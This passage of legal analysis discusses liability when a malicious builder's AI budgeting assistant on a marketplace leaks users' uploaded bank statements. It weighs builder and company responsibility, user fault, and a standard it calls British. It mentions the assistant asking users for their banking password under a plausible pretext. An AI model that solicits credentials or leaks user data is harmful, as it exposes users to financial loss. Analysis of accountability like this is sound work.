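The builder is the attacker and should pay. The company should remove the assistant, block the leak and tell everyone who used it, since they have no other way to find out. If the builder has disappeared, the company should pay when it ignored a complaint, advertised the assistant as safe after a poor review, or left open a leak it knew about. The case against the company is weaker if the builder used a new technique that a competent review would have missed.

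The user knew that a stranger had built the assistant, but that shouldn't reduce any compensation, because they were using the budgeting tool as advertised when they uploaded their bank statements. If they had typed in their online banking password at the assistant's request, there would be an argument for making them bear part of the loss. Even that might not be enough under a standard like the British one, particularly if the assistant had given a plausible reason for the request and the marketplace had told users that it checked every listing.
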